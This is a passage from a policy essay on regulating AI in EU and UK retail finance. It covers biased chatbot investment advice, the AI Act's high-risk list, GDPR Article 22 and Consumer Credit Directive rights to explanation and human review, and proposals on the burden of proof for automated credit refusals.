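In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) compared the portfolios that chatbots proposed for private investors with a benchmark on five kinds of risk: concentration in one country, concentration in a few industries, chasing recent trends, picking active investments over index funds, and high costs. The chatbots' advice scored worse on all five, and instructions designed to correct the biases only partly worked. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may do better. The result is still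 useful because the faults are ordinary ones. A portfolio full of American technology shares looks sensible to many investors, and it contains no factual error comparable to a wrong ISA limit.

People are likely to ask chatbots anyway. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, found that only 9% of consumers use traditional advice for financial decisions (techUK, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI impact on retail financial services*, 2026). About one in five UK adults would let AI act on their finances by itself within set limits (Dabo, *FCA report signals new era for AI in retail finance*, 2026). For most people, then, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no adviser, so moderately good automated advice could leave them better off.

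Chatbot advice can also displace better advice. Citizens Advice, a British charity that provides regulated debt advice, told the review that more of its clients now use and trust chatbots. It had seen chatbot advice that lacked nuance and cited fictional cases, and its advisers reported that some clients did not believe what the advisers told them. The suitability test offers limited help because it applies to investment firms, and a technology company whose general chatbot discusses shares may not count as one.

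Finance Watch says little about automated investment advice, and most of the case for concern comes from other people's work. In slides, Norwood lists robo-advice as a use of AI and "mis-selling risks" as a danger, but doesn't explain how robo-advice leads to mis-selling. Finance Watch's response to the Financial Stability Board mentions investment products only in passing, as something firms may be unable to explain.

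### Which systems count as high-risk

Finance Watch's broadest answer to all these problems is to classify every use of AI in retail finance as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's two financial entries, whose duties now start in December 2027, leave a good deal out. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, show how much:

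| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a mortgage | Yes |
| Interest rate set by a separate system | No |
| Credit assessment and interest rate in one integrated system | Yes |
| Life or health insurance premium | Yes |
| Car or home insurance premium | No |
| Decision on a health insurance claim | No |
| Investment advice | No, as the Act does not list it |

Some of these distinctions are hard to defend from a customer's point of view. Offering someone a loan at 40% interest is in effect a refusal, but a system used only to set the rate is exempt from the high-risk duties, even if it relies on the customer's credit score. The draft also excludes credit assessments for "leisure/travel loans" because it does not consider such loans essential services. This exclusion may matter little in practice, because a lender that uses one model for holiday loans and other personal loans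 still has to treat it as high-risk.

The draft is not binding and may change. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter on the Act, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Whether to widen the list

Finance Watch is right that the list is narrow. Of the five risks Norwood names, mis-selling and the denial of insurance claims fall almost entirely outside it, as does price discrimination in car and home insurance. Under a wider list, firms would have to test their data for bias, keep records and arrange human oversight. By doing so, a motor insurer could discover a proxy that raises premiums in poor districts, which it might otherwise never look for.

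The opposing view is that financial firms already answer to specialised supervisors under detailed rules, and that a second set of duties would add cost and confusion. The European Parliament (2025) leaned this way in a November resolution on AI in finance, which favoured guidance on applying existing law over new legislation. In Britain, the FCA similarly considers its existing framework broadly fit for purpose, according to Forvis Mazars' *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026).

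This argument is much stronger for investment advice than for insurance pricing. MiFID II specifies what information a robo-adviser must collect and what a good recommendation must achieve, so high-risk status would mostly add checks on the software behind it. No comparable EU rule bars motor insurers from charging loyal customers more, a practice known as price walking. Britain can rely on its sector rules here partly because the FCA wrote a rule against it.

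Classifying the optimiser as high-risk would not supply the missing rule either. An insurer could train it on accurate, unbiased data, document it fully and have a competent employee oversee it. The optimiser could then meet the Act's requirements and still charge the loyal driver €560, because the insurer designed it to do so. Finance Watch seems to recognise this limit, since its July 2025 report, as quoted by MLex, also asked for rules on risks that "cannot be adequately addressed in the AI Act".

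The Act also applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary of the Actuarial Association of Europe's response to the draft, lists that definition among the issues under consultation. A robo-adviser that looks up portfolios in a fixed table might fall outside it, as might an insurer that raises every renewal premium by 5% a year. Overcharging harms customers whether or not the software counts as AI, which is a good reason to ban the practice itself and define it without reference to the technology used.

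## Whether consumers can contest a decision they cannot understand

The last of the five risks Norwood lists is that consumers cannot seek redress. To get redress, a refused loan applicant has to find out that software was involved, obtain the reasons, show that there was an error, get a person to reconsider the decision and, if she lost money, win compensation.

Suppose she applies online for a €10,000 loan in early December 2026. The lender's neural network deducts 40 points because she has both moved house and changed jobs recently. That leaves her 30 points below the cut-off, and the lender refuses her within seconds. Four EU rules could help her:

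| Rule | What it offers her | Start date | Effect of the omnibus laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Information about the logic of an automated decision, and human review | May 2018 | Commission proposed loosening Article 22; not adopted |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Notice, explanation and review | 20 November 2026 | None |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that the lender uses a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 | Sixteen-month delay |
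| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role in the decision | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute | No direct change |

### Learning that software made the decision

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), requires the clearest notice. Under Article 18, a lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing to assess her creditworthiness, it must say so and tell her about her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), so she is among the first applicants who can use them.

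A directive takes effect through national laws, which may be vague. In a presentation on the directive, Muller noted that Germany's draft bill did not specify the duty to explain credit decisions. The directive also does not cover mortgages. An older mortgage directive requires lenders to disclose when a refusal was automated but gives no comparable right to a review.

The lender owes her this notice whether it used a neural network or a simple scorecard, because the duty depends on automated processing. The AI Act is narrower because, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*, Commission guidance excludes simpler traditional statistical models from the Act's definition of an AI system. Someone refused credit on the basis of an old scorecard may therefore have no rights under the Act.

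### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let customers give their view and contest the decision, and must offer human intervention, meaning review by a person with the authority to change the decision. These safeguards probably matter more to loan applicants than the prohibition itself.

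It is harder to say who made the decision when a lender buys its scores from another company. In the CJEU's SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

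The CJEU held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. On a narrower reading, the customer might get an explanation from neither company, because the bureau would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

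Companies can still argue about how strongly a lender relies on a score. If loan officers weigh it against bank statements and often depart from it, a bureau has a decent case that Article 22 does not apply. The applicant with the 40-point deduction has an easier case that it does, since no employee looked at her application before the lender refused it. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision Article 22 covers.

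In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22, in the package that also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The change would have let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that this change appeared to have been dropped from the member states' compromise text. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said the file was on its way to Parliament. Article 22 applies unchanged until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

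### What the lender has to explain

Where Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that means in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on the European consumer law blog. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

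According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it.

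A lender can make this comparison even with a neural network, by rerunning it with one input changed. It could then tell the applicant that it would have approved her if she had kept either her old home or her old job. The Court suggested the comparison but did not require it in every case.

A company can no longer withhold information about a decision simply by claiming trade secrecy. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. But the customer has to start proceedings to benefit from this, and they can take too long for someone who needs a loan to replace a broken car. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and its ruling did not settle her dispute.

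The Consumer Credit Directive is more direct. It requires the lender to give, on request, a "clear and comprehensible explanation" that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Its start date is uncertain. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice it follows the high-risk timetable, which starts in December 2027. That reading is reasonable because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part,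 so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, and that the list already exists.

This dispute matters little to the loan applicant, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It matters more to a life insurance customer whose premium depends on a model, because she has no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive and Article 22 does not protect her if an employee made the final decision. Article 86 would protect her, because it covers any significant decision based on the system's output. However, an insurer could argue that the exemption for systems already on the market means it owes no explanation for an older model.

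An explanation may also fail to justify the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) finds the usual explanation methods inadequate for credit scoring and argues for "justifiable AI" and a broad reading of "explanation". An applicant may know that recently moving and changing jobs lowered her score by 40 points, but not whether that was a sensible reason to refuse her. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to show her something like the default rate among earlier borrowers who had also recently moved and changed jobs.

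### Showing an error

Errors in the data are the easiest to prove. If a credit bureau still lists a bill as unpaid two years after a consumer settled it, she can send the receipt and use her GDPR right to have the record corrected.

A wrong prediction is much harder to contest. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. If 12 in every 100 similar borrowers do default, the estimate is accurate, but the other 88 would have repaid, and the applicant cannot prove in advance that she is one of them.

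It is difficult for a consumer to show discrimination because the evidence is in approval rates for whole groups, while the right of access covers only the consumer's own data. A supervisor could compare those rates, but the consumer may not know which authority to ask. Hogan Lovells notes that different national regulators may enforce the GDPR and the AI Act, with no formal mechanism for aligning the two.

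A borrower who proves an error is still not entitled to the loan. The directive allows lenders to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations, so correcting the error gets her a new assessment, which may lead to another refusal.

### Asking a person to decide again

The Consumer Credit Directive gives credit applicants a broader right to human review than the GDPR does. Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, whereas the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The right therefore still applies if an employee approves each refusal with a click. Applicants may express their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

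Norwood wants similar rights in other financial laws, although Finance Watch calls human intervention "impractical, if not impossible". The two positions are compatible if a reviewer can decide without explaining the model. Suppose the applicant takes home €2,600 a month and spends €1,900 on rent and living costs. At 7% interest over three years, the loan would cost her about €309 a month, which she can afford from the remaining €700. She tells the reviewer that she moved house to take a permanent, better-paid job. The reviewer can approve the loan on these facts, much as a loan officer would have before neural networks. The directive also requires lenders to document the information behind each assessment, so the reviewer should have a file to consult.

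The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers decide afresh. In an experiment reported in 2025 by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow the advice of a discriminatory system as that of one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

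In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report a more encouraging result from an American child-maltreatment hotline, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

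Much of the difference may be because the hotline staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them. A loan reviewer who sees only the application form and the score has little reason to disagree with the model, while one who has spoken to the applicant may know, for example, why she moved. Neither study tested how reviewers respond after a customer has complained. A complaint might make them more careful or more defensive.

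The reviewer's incentives also favour refusal. If she approves a loan that later defaults, her employer can trace the loss to her, but a wrongful refusal goes unnoticed. The legal scholar Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, thinks the directive's safeguards may have only a limited effect for consumers.

Lenders could improve human review by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score, though the directive does not require this. But a network that predicts default better than people do will sometimes be right when the reviewer disagrees, and some of the extra borrowers approved this way would end up with debts they can't repay. So Finance Watch can consistently ask for human review only if it drops the claim that intervention is close to impossible. It would also need to ask for more than a right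 to review, since a reviewer who has no new information and sees the model's answer first may repeat it.

### Compensation and the burden of proof

Suppose the applicant borrows the €10,000 elsewhere at 15% instead of 7%. Over three years she pays about €1,360 more in interest. To recover that money from the first lender, she would normally have to prove that it did something wrong and that this was why she didn't get the loan.

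Existing law gives consumers some help. The GDPR provides compensation for financial and other harm caused by an infringement, and a firm escapes liability only if it proves that it was not responsible. The consumer still has to prove the infringement, the harm and the link between them. In cases of racial or sex discrimination in access to services, EU law moves the burden of proof to the firm once the claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. This helps a consumer who can obtain such facts, but it does not cover a lender that was merely careless with its data.

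The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made such claims easier. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved fault and met certain other conditions, the court would have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output, unless the firm showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The following month, Finance Watch called for a clear liability system for AI in finance, as Table.Media's *Finance Watch* (2025) reported.

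Norwood now asks for a law "similar to the AI Liability Directive" that would reverse the burden of proof in favour of the claimant. This goes further than the withdrawn directive, in which the Commission avoided a full reversal because it did not want to expose firms to much greater liability.

The difference could decide the applicant's case. Suppose the lender trained its network on records that wrongly marked as defaulters hundreds of people who had moved house. Under the withdrawn directive, she would first have had to prove this, perhaps with documents the court ordered the lender to disclose. The court could then have presumed that the bad records lowered her score. The lender could have rebutted this by retraining the model on corrected records and showing that she would still have failed. Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, she would not have to find the bad records, because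 the lender would have to prove that its data and testing were sound. If it could, she would lose, even if she would have repaid the loan in full.

A fair argument for putting this burden on the lender is that it has the model and the records and can rerun the calculation cheaply. But fully reversing it could produce many weak claims. If defending a case costs €3,000 and the claimant wants €1,360, a lender will often pay even when it did nothing wrong. It may pass the cost on to borrowers, approve doubtful applicants to avoid lawsuits, or go back to a scorecard that falls outside the definition of AI, which could be less accurate and no fairer.

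These objections are strongest against a law that would presume fault from a refusal alone. They are much weaker against a law that compels disclosure and presumes causation once the claimant has proved a breach, which is roughly what the Commission proposed. It would also make sense to apply such a rule to all automated decisions, since customers cannot inspect a secret scorecard any more than they can inspect a neural network. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), BEUC avoids having to define AI by asking for an adjusted burden of proof in consumer cases generally.

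The applicant could not use the new Product Liability Directive to recover her €1,360. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect very hard to show. But it compensates people for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, and its recitals state that purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability.

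### Refused insurance claims and unsuitable robo-advice

Someone whose insurer refuses a claim has fewer rights to an explanation than the loan applicant but a stronger position in court. Claims handling is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 86 does not apply, and no insurance law offers the review that the Consumer Credit Directive does. The GDPR provides for human review only if the refusal was solely automated. But the policyholder has a contract, and if it covers burst pipes and a burst pipe did €3,000 of damage, the insurer owes her the money regardless of its software's output. A court can assess the claim from the policy and the plumber's report without examining the model. Opacity can still hurt her if a fraud model delays payment for months and she doesn't know why, or if she assumes the computer must be right and gives up.

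A customer given unsuitable robo-advice can also often prove her case without understanding the software. If the adviser invested her house deposit in shares when she needed the money within two years, the main evidence is her questionnaire answers, the portfolio and the firm's written reasons for its advice. She is more likely to have trouble noticing the problem, since she may not question the advice until share prices fall. She then has to show how much of her loss the advice caused. EU investment law largely leaves compensation to national courts.

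Her right to human review is less certain. Article 22 may cover software that manages her portfolio by itself, but a recommendation she is free to reject may not count as a decision. Since June 2026, EU rules on distance selling have let consumers ask for a person when a financial firm uses online tools to explain a contract, but this right covers explanations of the contract, not reviews of advice. BETTER FINANCE (2024) wants retail investors to be able to request human review of any AI-driven decision. For the customer saving for a house, such a review would be most useful before she invests, while the reviewer could still ask when she needs the money.
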